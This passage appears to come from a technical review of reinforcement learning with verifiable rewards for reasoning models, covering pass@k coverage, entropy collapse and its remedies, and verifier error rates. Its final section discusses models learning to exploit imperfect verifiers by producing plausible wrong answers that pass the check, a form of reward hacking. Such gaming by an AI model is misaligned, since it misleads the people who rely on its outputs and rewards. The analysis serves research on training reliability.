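ProRL levelled off after 3,000 steps. *BroRL* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) continued training from that point, once with the usual 16 rollouts per problem and once with 512. The 16-rollout run raised the mathematics score from 61.7 to 62.0 in 535 steps, while its puzzle score rose briefly and then fell back. The 512-rollout run raised mathematics from 61.7 to 63.0 and puzzles from 61.3 to 63.1 in 191 steps. After 98 hours, it already scored higher on every measure than the 16-rollout run did after 134 hours.

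Liu and colleagues explain this with a simplified model of a single token choice. They show that rewarding the sampled correct options and penalising the sampled wrong ones always pushes the total probability of correct options up, but options outside the sample can push it down. A correct option outside the sample may also lose probability itself. An option with a probability of 1% is missing from 85% of samples of 16, but from only 0.6% of samples of 512. In a simulation with 128,000 options, 10,000 of them correct, no correct option lost probability when the samples were very large.

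However, the language model's scores all measure first-try accuracy. They show that training can raise accuracy past a plateau, but not that it enabled the model to solve problems it previously couldn't solve even with repeated tries.

### Why most updates cannot raise pass@256

Chen and colleagues start from the formula for pass@k. When a problem's success rate p rises slightly, its pass@k rises by that amount times

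k(1 − p)^(k − 1)

For k = 256, this factor is 256 at p = 0 and about 4 × 10⁻¹³ at p = 1/8. If one of eight rollouts succeeds, the best simple estimate of p is 1/8, and pass@256 is then within about 10⁻¹⁵ of 1. Further training on that problem can make success more reliable but can hardly raise pass@256. Chen and colleagues call such updates overtraining with respect to that measure. Most updates in an ordinary run come from problems with at least one success, so most are overtraining in this sense.

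Eight rollouts give only a rough estimate. A model with a pass@256 of 99% on a problem will still fail all eight tries 87% of the time, so the apparently unsolved problems include many that the model can solve.

More seriously, the calculation treats each problem separately, so it leaves out any improvement on unsolved problems that comes from training on solvable ones. The case that training can extend what a model solves therefore depends on experiments.

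Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 7,500 competition problems for 20 epochs (passes through the set). The share of problems it solved in at least seven of eight attempts grew from 16% to 64%. After the fifth epoch, success on the training problems rose from 68.7% to 77.1%, but accuracy on separate problems from the same source stayed at about 72%. On two harder benchmarks, Minerva and OlympiadBench, average accuracy on a single attempt (pass@1) rose only from 37.3% to 37.7% between epochs 5 and 20, while the average share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

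Wu and colleagues saw a similar trend in a 300-step run with DAPO on a smaller model. On OlympiadBench, the model had gained 13 problems and lost 22 by step 30. By step 300, the gains had shrunk to 5 and losses had grown to 61. On AIME 2025 and Minerva, gains exceeded losses at some points in the middle of the run, but not at the end.

### How solid are the gains?

The claim that falling averages hide new abilities needs evidence about individual problems. In the overtraining study, the base model failed all 256 tries at each of 265 problems from three benchmarks. After two epochs of training, the model solved 70 of these problems at least once. After 20 epochs, it solved 38 of them, and it no longer solved 152 of the 711 problems that the base model had solved.

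Some of these changes are luck. If a problem's success rate stays the same, and two sets of 256 tries contain c successes between them, the chance that all c fall in the second set is

C(256, c) / C(512, c)

This is 50% for a single success and about 3% for five. The table sorts the changes at epoch 20 by number of successes, counting the trained model's successes for gains and the base model's for losses.

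| Successes in 256 tries | Problems gained | Problems lost |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 38 | 152 |
| At least 2 | 17 | 91 |
| At least 5 | 3 | 32 |

The evidence is strong for the losses but weak for the gains. Three gains out of 265 candidates could easily be due to chance. Better evidence for gains is that 68 problems stayed solvable for at least two consecutive checkpoints, but this could also happen with a low, constant success rate. The base model solves about 71% of OlympiadBench in this analysis, compared with 78.5% in the study's main results, where any correct boxed answer counts. If the tracking used a stricter rule, some of the gains may be improvements in formatting.

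Another experiment restricted training to problems with a given number of successes among the eight rollouts. Training only on problems with no successes raised pass@256 above the base model's on both harder benchmarks. Training on problems with more successes tended to lower pass@256, with larger drops as the number of successes rose.

This result shows that the choice of training problems affects coverage, but much less clearly that the model acquired a new way of reasoning. GRPO compares each answer with the others in its group, so a group with no correct answers provides no signal. This experiment instead gave every wrong answer a reward of −1, without that comparison. The model therefore learned only to avoid the wrong answers it had just produced, which shifted probability to other answers. That can make a rare correct solution more likely to appear, or preserve one that ordinary training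 would have made too unlikely to sample.

### Bayesian Boundary Gating

Chen and colleagues turned their analysis into a training method, Bayesian Boundary Gating (BBG). It starts by treating every success rate as equally likely, updates this assumption after seeing m successes in n rollouts, and calculates how much a small improvement on the problem should raise pass@k on average:

u(m; n, k) = k × ∏ (n − m + j) / (n + 1 + j), for j from 1 to k − 1

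This number becomes the problem's weight in training. With eight rollouts and k set to 16, the weight is 6.0 for no successes, 2.1 for one, 0.7 for two and 0.2 for three. Problems with four or more successes drop out. The method also reduces the reward for correct answers to 0.3, a technique from earlier work. The table compares the method with REINFORCE, a standard algorithm, which weighted all problems equally.

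| Benchmark | Base, pass@1 (%) | BBG, pass@1 (%) | Base, pass@256 (%) | REINFORCE, pass@256 (%) | BBG, pass@256 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 64.5 | 75.6 | 96.2 | 92.0 | 96.6 |
| OlympiadBench | 28.5 | 37.1 | 78.5 | 68.7 | 78.5 |
| Minerva | 24.4 | 37.1 | 80.9 | 72.4 | 81.1 |
| AIME 2025 | 7.4 | 9.9 | 53.3 | 50.0 | 63.3 |

On the three larger benchmarks, BBG kept the base model's coverage and added almost nothing to it. The ten-point gain on AIME amounts to three problems out of 30, from a single training run. These results are good evidence that a model can become more accurate without losing coverage, but weak evidence that coverage grows. Stopping an ordinary run early also helps coverage. With a related algorithm, stopping after five epochs instead of 20 raised pass@256 on OlympiadBench from 73.7% to 77.4% but lowered pass@1 by about two points.

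### A curriculum with a teacher

Cai and colleagues report the largest gains in coverage, using a method called boundary-aware Curriculum RL that adds a small amount of training on a teacher model's solutions to RLVR. Each of its three rounds begins by sampling up to 256 answers to every training problem, to find the problems that the student model solves only after more than 32 tries or not at all. The teacher then writes worked solutions to between 20 and 43 of these problems, and the student learns to imitate them. Finally, ordinary GRPO trains the student on problems in a range of difficulty suited to its current level.

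Across five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, average pass@256 rose by 9.8 points over the base models, while plain RLVR lowered it by 0.5. The study reports a total of 538 problems, summed over the five models, that the base model never solved in 256 tries, and the trained model solved 226 of them. But its counts of problems still unsolved after training are inconsistent with its benchmark scores for all five models.

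The base models' scores are also strangely low. An 8-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek solved only 16.7% of the AIME 2024 problems in 256 tries. Wu and colleagues measured 83.3% for a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on the same problems with the same number of tries. This gap suggests that many responses hit the length limit or missed the required format. A few dozen worked examples could fix these faults without teaching any new mathematics.

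This result can be read as evidence for reinforcement learning or for distillation. In favor of reinforcement learning, the teacher contributes only 60 to 103 solutions per model over all three rounds, and GRPO does the rest of the training. But the teacher provides what RLVR lacks, which is correct solutions to problems on which the student's own rollouts fail. Yue and colleagues had already found that distillation from a stronger model widens coverage, so a critic of RLVR can accept the whole result.

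The study has no control group that learned only from the teacher's solutions, and none that followed the same curriculum without them, so it can't separate the two effects. I read it as evidence that reinforcement learning can build on a small amount of outside help, but not that it can work without any.

Repeating the rounds didn't always help a model solve more problems. One of the Qwen models left 113 of 1,948 training problems unsolved at the start, 41 after the first round and 45 after the third. Another improved in every round, going from 88 unsolved problems to 48.

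### When training reaches new solution paths

In *Decomposing Elements of Problem Solving*, Qin, Park and colleagues (2025) examined what reinforcement learning needs to succeed unaided. They first trained small Qwen models on competition mathematics with GRPO and gave each model 64 tries per problem at various temperatures. After training, the 1.5-billion-parameter model they studied most closely solved two more problems in a sample from its training set and no more on the test set. They call this limit a "coverage wall".

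To find its cause, they had another model judge whether each solution had the right plan and whether it carried the plan out correctly. Training mainly improved execution. It reduced elementary slips and contradictions but barely reduced errors about high-school mathematics. A model that lacks the right plan gains little from executing its usual plans more carefully.

Qin and colleagues then built a toy version of mathematical problem solving, in which they controlled everything the model had seen. Each question gives a starting state and a coded description of several actions. The model must decode the actions and apply them in order, using a memorised table of transitions. During pretraining, the questions also contain hints that usually match the right action, but these hints are no longer reliable during reinforcement learning and testing.

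Reinforcement learning raised coverage only slightly in this setting. Removing the misleading hints, reducing the number of possible actions, and providing four times as many problems for reinforcement learning each produced a larger gain on its own. Even with the extra problems, coverage remained below 100%.

These results suggest that a model must meet two conditions to reach new solution paths. First, it must sometimes try the right action by chance, which is easier when there are few actions and no misleading hints. Second, what it learns from a success must carry over to other problems with the same structure, which more varied practice encourages. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that the toy world is small enough to make lucky finds unusually common, so the conditions are probably harder to meet in practice.

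ProRL's puzzles come close to meeting these conditions. A program generates many puzzles of each type from the same rules, and an attempt can earn partial credit without fully solving the puzzle. Competition problems have less structure in common, which may be why the second version of ProRL gained only nine problems in mathematics.

### What both sides accept

The two sides share some authors and some conclusions. Four of ProRL's authors, including its first author, also co-wrote the study by Wu and colleagues, which found that trained models lose the ability to solve more problems than they gain. Both sides accept that RLVR makes a model far more reliable on problems it could already sometimes solve, and that standard recipes add few new ones. Neither side claims that this limit is inherent to reinforcement learning. Yue and colleagues confined their conclusion to current methods, and Liu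 and colleagues attribute the limits partly to too few rollouts.

When training takes a model from solving a problem once in several thousand tries to solving it on most tries, researchers still disagree about whether that counts as sharpening or a new ability.

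## The view that narrowing is a curable fault of the optimiser

The usual RLVR reward is 1 for every correct answer, so a model gains nothing by dropping one correct method in favour of another, yet trained models often do. On this view, the cause is the optimiser, here meaning the whole procedure that turns rewards into parameter changes, and a better procedure would prevent the narrowing. The mathematics behind this explanation is solid, but the evidence for the proposed fixes is weaker because many of the experiments report only accuracy on a single try.

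### Why the favourite wins

Suppose a model can respond to a problem in three ways. It uses one correct method with probability 0.3, a rarer correct method with probability 0.1, and a wrong method with probability 0.6. The network computes a score for each option, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. Policy gradient, the basic form of this kind of training, moves the logits in the direction that raises average reward fastest. Each logit changes by

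step size × probability of the option × (its reward − average reward)

The average reward here is 0.4. With a step size of 1, the logits change by 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 for the favourite correct method, 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06 for the rare one, and 0.6 × (−0.4) = −0.24 for the wrong one. The favourite goes from 3 times as likely as the rare method to 3 × e^(0.18 − 0.06) ≈ 3.4 times as likely.

Both correct methods have the same advantage, but training raises the probability of the favoured one more because the model samples it more often, about three times in ten rollouts compared with once for the rare method. GRPO's division by the standard deviation rescales all three changes equally, so it affects how fast the probabilities change but not the direction. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) reports a toy experiment with three correct outputs in which every probability was visible throughout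 training. Nearly all the probability ended up on the correct output that the model had preferred at the start.

The table continues the worked example in very small steps. Its last row shows the best possible result under a different objective, which penalises drift from the starting model.

| Stage | Favourite | Rare | Wrong | Favourite : rare | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 30.0% | 10.0% | 60.0% | 3.0 | 0.90 |
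| After one full step | 38.3% | 11.3% | 50.4% | 3.4 | 0.96 |
| Success rate of 90% | 80.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% | 8.0 | 0.64 |
| Success rate of 99% | 95.0% | 4.0% | 1.0% | 24 | 0.22 |
| Optimum with a drift penalty | 73.0% | 24.3% | 2.7% | 3.0 | 0.67 |

At first the rare method gains probability too, because both correct methods take it from the wrong one. It loses probability later, when few errors remain. d'Aliberti and colleagues show in an idealised model that if one correct mode starts out more probable than all the others, it ends up with all the probability.

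Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, derive the same dynamics but attribute the narrowing to the objective of maximising average reward. That goes too far, because a model that is always right earns the same reward with any mixture of correct methods. An update that added each option's advantage to its logit, without multiplying by its probability, would raise both correct logits by 0.6 and keep the ratio of their probabilities at 3. A cure is therefore plausible, because the fault lies in how the optimiser pursues the objective.

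The drift penalty in the last row is β times the KL divergence from the starting model. Wu and colleagues' formula for the ideal update implies that both correct methods gain by the same factor, here e^(1/β), so their ratio stays at 3. With β = 0.25 the factor is about 55, and the model succeeds 97% of the time while using the rare method for a quarter of its correct answers. Sinha and colleagues object that such a penalty only opposes the pressure towards collapse and needs careful tuning. In this small model any constant penalty eventually overcomes that pressure, but a weak one may take far longer than a real training run. Many training recipes omit the penalty.

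This mechanism explains why correct solutions to one problem become less varied. It does not by itself explain a loss of problem coverage, because a model that succeeds on a problem 99% of the time has a pass@256 of practically 1. For coverage to fall, the method the model favours must spread to problems where it doesn't work and displace a rarer method that does. Shared parameters make that possible, as in Zhou's account of boundary prompts, but the algebra doesn't show that it happens.

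### Entropy as something training spends

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, studied the same concentration at the level of tokens. They fitted a formula that links a model's score R to its policy entropy H:

R = −a · e^H + b

The constants a and b come from the fit. The score rises as entropy falls, reaching a ceiling of b − a at zero entropy. Cui and colleagues interpret this to mean that training uses up entropy to increase reward and stops improving when the entropy runs out.

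The experiments covered three algorithms and eleven open models from four families, with no KL penalty. According to a summary of *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, entropy fell by 73% in the first 200 steps, about a twelfth of the training, and the models had made 76% of their eventual gain by then. The formula gives the same proportions if entropy starts at about 0.3 and ends near zero.

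A good fit does not show that the score depends on entropy. In an ordinary run, each quantity moves steadily in one direction, so many formulas would fit. Entropy also falls harmlessly as the model stops making errors. The ceiling applies to runs in which nobody intervenes.

The explanation for the fall in entropy is better supported. Cui and colleagues show that the change in entropy depends on the covariance between how likely a token already is and how much the update raises its logit. Entropy falls when high-probability tokens tend to earn above-average rewards, and rises when they tend to be wrong. In the worked example, the most likely option is wrong, so the first step raises entropy from 0.90 to 0.96. In real runs, the covariance was usually positive, and entropy fell steadily.

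Cui and colleagues propose two fixes that act on a few tokens with high covariance. With the usual settings, as given in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* (2025), Clip-Cov randomly picks tokens with a covariance between 1 and 5, up to 0.02% of all tokens, and leaves them out of the update. KL-Cov instead ranks tokens by covariance and, in the version described in *HEALing Entropy Collapse* (2026), penalises the top 0.02% for moving away from the previous policy. In a batch of a million tokens, either method affects about 200.

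The *Recipe* documentation for verl, an open training library, reports that the approach beat GRPO by an average of 2.0% with a 7-billion-parameter model and 6.4% with a 32-billion-parameter one. The larger model gained about 15% on the two AIME sets.

### Giving unlikely tokens more room

*DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, proposed an earlier remedy. GRPO often makes several updates from one batch of rollouts. By default, it clips the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one to between 0.8 and 1.2. The upper limit is therefore 0.012 for a token that starts at 0.01, but 1.08 for a token that starts at 0.9, which can rise all the way to 1 without being clipped.

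DAPO raises the upper bound to 1.28 and keeps the lower one, a change its developers call Clip-Higher. A token whose probability rose by the maximum in every batch would go from 1% to over 50% in 16 batches, compared with 22 under the old bound. The developers kept the lower bound because loosening it would let updates push token probabilities towards zero. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) confirms the asymmetry, reporting that removing the upper bound raised entropy and removing the lower one reduced it.

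Clip-Higher's direct gain in accuracy was small. The DAPO team added its changes to GRPO one after another and measured average accuracy on AIME 2024. Clip-Higher raised the score from 36% to 38%, while filtering out groups whose answers were all correct or all wrong raised it from 42% to 50%. These scores don't measure pass@k.

Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes how a small developer tried these remedies in turn on a 4-billion-parameter search agent. In the first run, entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps, equivalent to going from 1.21 equally likely tokens at each position to 1.07. Nothing crashed, but the rollouts became alike and earned similar rewards, so learning stalled.

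The next two runs added a bonus for high entropy. A small bonus didn't stop entropy from falling, and a large one made the model produce incoherent text. Verma found no intermediate setting that worked throughout training, because the pressure towards collapse changes while the bonus stays fixed. Clip-Higher only delayed the collapse. The fifth run combined it with Clip-Cov, and entropy oscillated less and less before settling. Each setup was run only once, so the results illustrate the problem but are weak evidence for which fix works best.

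### Entropy-preserving training on AppWorld

In *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning*, Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (2026) made a fuller comparison, with three runs per method. They trained Qwen3 models on 90 tasks from AppWorld, a benchmark in which a model writes code to operate simulated apps, and tested them on 168 normal and 417 harder tasks.

The paper introduces two of the methods. REPO-R strengthens the reward for unlikely tokens in successful rollouts and softens the punishment for unlikely tokens in failed ones. It adjusts both effects to hold entropy near its starting value. ADAPO varies DAPO's upper clipping bound between 1.2 and 1.32 for the same purpose. The comparison also includes RLOO, an older method that scores each rollout against the average of the others and makes only one update per batch. The table shows results for the 32-billion-parameter model, with the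 change in entropy at the best checkpoint.

| Method | Normal tasks solved (%) | Harder tasks solved (%) | Change in entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 67 | 46 | −57% |
| GRPO with entropy bonus | 71 | 49 | +27% |
| DAPO | 73 | 52 | +298% |
| REPO-R | 73 | 54 | +7% |
| ADAPO | 78 | 58 | +102% |
| RLOO | 77 | 61 | −36% |

Every method that kept more entropy than GRPO also scored higher, but among those methods, the ranking by score had little relation to entropy. RLOO lost over a third of its entropy and did best on the harder tasks, while DAPO's entropy quadrupled and its score was middling. Petrenko and colleagues argue that entropy over the whole run matters more than its final value, and found that cumulative entropy rose with accuracy.

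They also traced part of the collapse to rounding. Common training software stores the model's outputs in a 16-bit format called bfloat16, which makes the computed ratio of new to old probability slightly too large on average. Tokens whose probability is rising then hit the upper bound too early, and those whose probability is falling hit the lower bound too late, the reverse of what DAPO intends. The rounding changed the outcome for fewer than 0.1% of tokens. Yet when the team corrected it and switched to a more precise 16-bit format, DAPO's entropy on the 8-billion-parameter model grew rapidly instead of collapsing. Some published cases of entropy collapse may therefore be artefacts of numerical precision.

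The starting model also matters. With the older Qwen2.5-32B, it was RLOO whose entropy collapsed quickly, while LOOP, a close relative of GRPO, kept its entropy and scored slightly higher.

### Small corrections to individual tokens

Two further methods rebalance updates token by token. *STARE* (Luo, Sun and colleagues, 2026) builds on the observation that a successful rollout consists mostly of tokens the model expected. Reinforcing those tokens lowers entropy, while reinforcing the few surprising ones raises it. GRPO gives both the same advantage, so entropy falls overall because the expected tokens are more numerous. STARE multiplies the advantage of the most surprising 10% of tokens in successful rollouts by 1.1, but only when average entropy is below 0.3.

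Luo and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model for 5,000 steps. With an improved form of GRPO, entropy approached zero within 1,000 steps and accuracy on AIME stopped rising. With STARE, entropy stayed near 0.3 and accuracy rose until the end. STARE averaged 54.4% on six benchmarks, compared with 49.1% for the GRPO variant, and its pass@32 on AIME was higher throughout. This is among the best evidence that preserving entropy can help with repeated tries, although 32 tries are few for measuring coverage and the comparison is with GRPO, not the base model.

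On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization (OPEFO), by Xu and colleagues, estimates whether each token's update will raise or lower entropy and totals each group separately. It then scales the larger total down and the smaller one up so that they balance. If the entropy-lowering updates add up to 3 and the entropy-raising ones to 1, it multiplies the first by 0.5 and the second by 1.5.

Both studies suggest that a slight imbalance causes the collapse in entropy. OPEFO's average correction was only 0.001, so the entropy-lowering updates outweighed the others by about 0.2%. In STARE, even a multiplier of 1.01 slowed the fall. A multiplier of 2.0 made entropy grow out of control when nothing switched the correction off.

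Xu and colleagues also measured what several remedies recover with many tries. The table shows their results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on AIME 2024.

| Method | Pass@1 (%) | Pass@64 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, 8 updates per batch | 26.7 | 65.6 |
| GRPO, 1 update per batch | 32.6 | 66.5 |
| Entropy bonus | 31.7 | 54.9 |
| Clip-Higher | 30.5 | 63.3 |
| Clip-Cov | 32.2 | 64.7 |
| KL-Cov | 32.6 | 65.5 |
| OPEFO | 34.5 | 68.4 |

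The four established remedies all raised accuracy on one try, but none raised pass@64 above ordinary GRPO's. If they are meant to preserve breadth, the gain should have appeared at 64 tries instead. OPEFO improved both, but its pass@64 was less than two points above that of GRPO with one update per batch, which is smaller than the 3.3 points that one problem is worth in this set of 30. The table omits the base model's results, so it can't show whether any method kept the original coverage.

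The numbers have other weaknesses. With the entropy bonus, the score falls from 46.9% at 8 tries to 43.9% at 16, although extra tries cannot lower pass@k on the same samples. In a separate test of OPEFO's components, the baseline is labelled as GRPO with one update per batch, but its scores are those the main results give for eight updates. Compared with the right baseline, correcting only one of the two groups of tokens adds less than one point.

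### Changing what the model trains for

Other remedies change the objective and leave entropy alone. One is to maximise pass@k instead of pass@1. For a single problem with success rate p, this multiplies the ordinary update by k(1 − p)^(k − 1). The multiplier is the same for every option, so the model in the worked example would follow the same path and still prefer the favourite 8 to 1 when it reached 90% success.

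A pass@k objective changes the speed of training. With k = 8, training on a problem runs at about a fifth of its normal speed when the success rate is 40%, and practically stops at 90%. The objective therefore protects variety by barely training on problems the model already solves. Bayesian Boundary Gating works on this principle, which is consistent with it raising pass@1 while keeping the base model's pass@256 on the larger benchmarks.

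Negative reinforcement trains a model mainly or only on its failures. In the worked example, rewarding one success of the favourite method raises its logit by 0.7 and lowers the rare method's by 0.1, because the favourite takes probability from everything else. Punishing one wrong answer raises the logits of both correct methods, the favourite's by 0.3 and the rare one's by 0.1. Averaged over many rollouts, the two kinds of training shift the balance towards the favourite equally fast. But the rare method is missing from 43% of groups of eight rollouts, and in those groups training on successes alone can only make it less likely. Training on failures avoids this problem.

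The measured effects fit this account. In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, training only on tokens with positive or zero advantages caused the worst entropy collapse, while training only on those with negative or zero advantages kept entropy high. Chen and colleagues' gain in pass@256 from problems with no successes also fits it. However, weighting training towards failures lowers accuracy on a single try. Among results that Luo and colleagues collected from earlier work, a method weighted this way averaged 41.6% with a 7-billion-parameter model, compared with 43.8% for GRPO.

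Another family of fixes changes the penalty for drifting from the base model. GRPO's optional penalty is KL(π‖π_ref), where π is the trained model and π_ref the base model. It averages over the trained model's outputs, so a method the model has almost stopped using barely affects it. The reverse, KL(π_ref‖π), is called mass-covering. It averages over the base model's outputs, so it grows without limit as the trained model's probability of producing any of them approaches zero. If a rare method's probability has fallen to one in a million while the overall success rate is 95%, the mass-covering penalty pulls the method's logit back about 8,000 times as hard as GRPO's does, for the same penalty weight β.

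The ordinary penalty has had mixed results. *Scaling Up RL* lists it among three measures that slowed entropy collapse, but it helped coverage in Zhou's experiments and hurt it in Yue and colleagues'. KL-Cov, as *HEALing Entropy Collapse* defines it, uses the mass-covering order, but it compares the model with its previous version instead of the base model and applies to very few tokens. Its pass@64 matched GRPO's. None of these experiments tested a mass-covering penalty that protects the base model's methods.

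Sinha and colleagues propose the most direct repair, which is to divide each reward by how often the outcome occurs in its group. Three rollouts with a common correct answer then together earn the same reward as one rollout with a rare correct answer. In the worked example, one step under the exact version of this rule reduces the ratio between the correct methods' probabilities from 3 to about 2, and further steps reduce it until the methods are equally likely. On a two-dimensional grid with four equally good regions, GRPO settled on one, while the modified version found all four.

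This approach needs a rule for when two answers count as different. In graph colouring, the rule can compare the colourings themselves. But in most mathematics problems every correct rollout ends in the same number, so grouping rollouts by final answer cannot distinguish the methods used to reach it. Unlikeliness rewards don't need such a rule, because they give more reward to correct rollouts to which the model assigned lower probability.

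### Better starting points

A model can also start reinforcement learning with a broader range of reasoning. Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Offline Exploration-Aware Fine-Tuning for Long-Chain Mathematical Reasoning*, fine-tuned a student model on 50,000 correct solutions from a teacher model, favouring those to which the student assigned low probability. A second version of the method also lowered the probability of confident errors.

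After this fine-tuning, a 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 69.4% with many tries (64 or 128, depending on the benchmark), compared with 64.0% after fine-tuning on randomly chosen solutions. RLVR then raised its pass@1 from 25.6% to 29.0% but lowered its many-try score slightly, to 68.8%. The model fine-tuned on randomly chosen solutions also lost about a point with many tries. Better preparation gave the model a lasting lead but didn't stop the decline. Since the solutions came from a teacher, the extra coverage is a benefit of distillation.

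Too much fine-tuning can have the opposite effect. In *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026), the pass@10 of a model fine-tuned for one pass over its data rose from 0.748 to 0.824 during GRPO. For a model fine-tuned for nearly six passes, it fell from 0.527 to 0.176. That model's pass@1 also fell, from 0.085 to 0.020, so its performance got worse overall, beyond any narrowing.

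### Does entropy measure exploration?

Many of these remedies assume that a model with more entropy explores more. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning with Exploration*, argue that high entropy is a sign of exploratory reasoning, and some observations support this. The surprising tokens that STARE reinforced included "but", "instead" and "verification", words a model uses to change course or check itself. A modified GRPO in *ReCo* (2026) ended with an entropy of 0.164 instead of 0.041, and its rollouts used more varied approaches at similar accuracy.

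But entropy can stay high without improving results. Petrenko and colleagues also trained the 32-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics, where DAPO's entropy at the best checkpoint was 519% above its starting value. DAPO solved 43% of AIME 2024 problems, while GRPO solved 51%. The limit of 4,096 tokens per response may have lowered the scores of models that write long responses. In Xu's comparison, the entropy bonus made entropy rise sharply after about 400 steps and produced the worst pass@64 in the table.

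Entropy can also fall without any loss. In the same experiments, GRPO with one update per batch lost nearly all its entropy, yet it had a higher pass@64 than every remedy except OPEFO. In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, a run with one update per batch ended with an entropy of 0.118, and a run with two ended with 0.023. They averaged 74.4% and 73.2% on what appears to be a pass@k measure, and the lower-entropy run scored higher on AIME 2024, 70.0% to 63.3%.

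*Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) tests the assumption across several methods and two model sizes, and finds that ranking the methods by entropy does not give the same order as ranking them by accuracy or pass@64. GTPO drove entropy close to zero early in training, yet the larger model trained with it still solved 71.0% of MATH-500. Late in one run with Clip-Cov, a method meant to keep training stable, accuracy fell from 60.8% to 0.2% within 400 steps because responses reached the length limit before giving a final answer.

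Entropy can miss the variety that matters. In the worked example, policy gradient at 90% success and the optimum with a drift penalty have almost the same entropy, 0.64 and 0.67. Average token entropy cannot distinguish them, even though policy gradient favours its most likely method 8 to 1 and the optimum only 3 to 1.

Low entropy seems to limit what a model can learn next. Petrenko and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics and then on AppWorld, and repeated the experiment in the opposite order. Both times, the model first trained with GRPO did significantly worse in the second stage than models whose first training had preserved their entropy.

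## The view that imperfect verifiers teach plausible answers

RLVR reinforces any answer that passes the check. If some wrong answers are plausible enough to pass, a model can earn more reward by producing more of them. On this view, training teaches the model to produce plausible wrong answers as well as correct ones, and a rising reward doesn't show which have become more common.

This view differs from the claim that training narrows reasoning, because a model could learn to write convincing wrong answers and still keep every correct method it had. There is good evidence that models learn to exploit some verifiers, but much less evidence that verifier errors narrow reasoning.

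### How often verifiers err

Gupta and Joshi conclude that the direction of a verifier's errors depends on what it checks and who built it. Rules that match final answers err mostly by rejecting correct ones, unit tests err mostly by accepting wrong programs, and models used as judges usually err towards accepting. The table gives examples from their survey, plus one from *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026), in which a mathematically trained author rechecked 177 verdicts by hand. The percentages don't all have the same denominator, so only large differences between rows mean much.

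| Verifier | False negatives | False positives |
|---|---|---|
| Answer-matching rules, mathematics | 7–14% of correct answers | At most 1% of accepted answers |
| Original unit tests of MBPP, a set of short Python exercises | Not given | 15.3% of accepted programs fail a larger set of tests |
| AceMath-7B-RM, a trained reward model | 39.2% of correct answers | 2.0% of wrong answers |
| Weak judging model with science rubrics | 4.4% | 19.8% |
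| Symbolic checkers for counterexamples | 2 of 76 rejected answers | 2 of 101 accepted answers |

On general science questions, answer-matching rules reject 42–65% of correct answers. Formal proof checkers such as Lean certify that a proof establishes a formal statement, but that statement may not express the intended problem.

Most verifier error rates are measured on a fixed set of answers, but a model's answers change during training. One verifier that worked without reference answers caught 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a strong one. An error rate measured before training may therefore be too low for the answers the model gives later.

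### Random errors mostly slow learning

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analyse a verifier that errs at random. It rewards a correct answer with probability 1 − FNR and a wrong one with probability FPR, where FNR and FPR are the false negative and false positive rates. The difference between the two is the learning signal:

J = 1 − FPR − FNR

The judging model from the first section accepts 33.6% of wrong answers and rejects 16.2% of correct ones. Correct answers therefore receive an average reward of 0.84 and wrong ones 0.34, which gives J = 0.50. According to the theory, training with this J takes roughly twice as many steps to reach the same accuracy as training with a perfect verifier, which has J = 1.

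The theory predicts that wrong answers gradually disappear whenever J is above zero. When J is zero, the reward carries no information and accuracy drifts. When J is below zero, wrong answers receive more reward than correct ones and eventually replace them.

To test this, Rad and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on about 10,000 Python problems and flipped the verifier's verdicts at chosen rates, with five runs per setting. The model initially solved 12.8% of the validation problems on the first try. After 1,410 steps, it solved 20.8% with J = 1, 18.6% with J = 0.7, 13.4% with J = 0 and 0.16% with J = −0.1. As the theory predicts, accuracy rose when J was positive and fell when J was negative. The theory also predicts that noisy training eventually reaches the same accuracy as clean training, but these runs were too short to show that. If training includes a penalty for drifting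 from the base model, the same equations predict lower final accuracy when J is lower.

The kind of error mattered too. At J = 0.3, the model reached 16.0% when all the errors were false negatives and 14.6% when they were all false positives. GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the rewards, σ, may explain this. In the theory, the average advantage of correct answers exceeds that of wrong ones by J/σ. The table applies this formula to problems of different difficulty.

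| Model's success rate | Perfect verifier | FNR of 70%, no false positives | FPR of 70%, no false negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10.1 | 5.5 | 0.66 |
| 50% | 2.0 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 99% | 10.1 | 0.66 | 5.5 |

On a hard problem, wrong answers are so numerous that most rewards go to false positives, which leaves almost no useful training signal. False negatives do comparable damage on problems the model nearly always solves. The model in this experiment failed most of its problems, so false positives should have harmed it more than false negatives, and they did.

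The theory also covers competition between correct methods. As in the previous section's example, the method that is most common at the start displaces the others even if the verifier is perfect. Random errors slow this competition and the growth of accuracy by the same factor. Two models, one trained with a perfect verifier and one with a noisy one, should therefore have the same mix of correct methods when they reach 80% accuracy. If the theory is right, random errors don't explain narrowing.

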